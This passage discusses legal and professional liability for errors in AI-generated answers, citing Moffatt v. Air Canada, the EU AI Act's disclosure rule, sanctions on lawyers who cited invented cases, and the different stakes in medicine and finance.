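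Companies that offer an AI system to the public can be liable too. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. By the same reasoning, a bank or hospital whose assistant cites a nonexistent rule probably couldn't avoid liability just because the real rule was on its site.

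Disclosing that an answer comes from AI doesn't remove this responsibility either. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Disclosure may prompt someone to check the citations, but it doesn't make them any better. Courts that punished lawyers for citing invented cases faulted them for failing to verify the citations and didn't accept the tool's error as an excuse.

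Medicine follows much the same principle. Irons and colleagues note that healthcare, like research, tends to hold the user responsible for the accuracy of AI-extracted data. A doctor who acts on a false guideline citation would normally be responsible for the treatment, although the law differs between countries and the hospital or software company might share the liability. A student who repeats the citation in an exam risks far less, and so gets little practice in checking citations, a skill that will matter later.

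Mistakes in finance are often easier to reverse than mistakes in medicine. An accountant can often correct a tax return, and a firm can refund a fee, as Deloitte did in part. A hospital may compensate a patient for a delayed operation, but it can't undo the delay. Doctors therefore have to do more of the checking before they act on an answer, when they are also most likely to be in a hurry.
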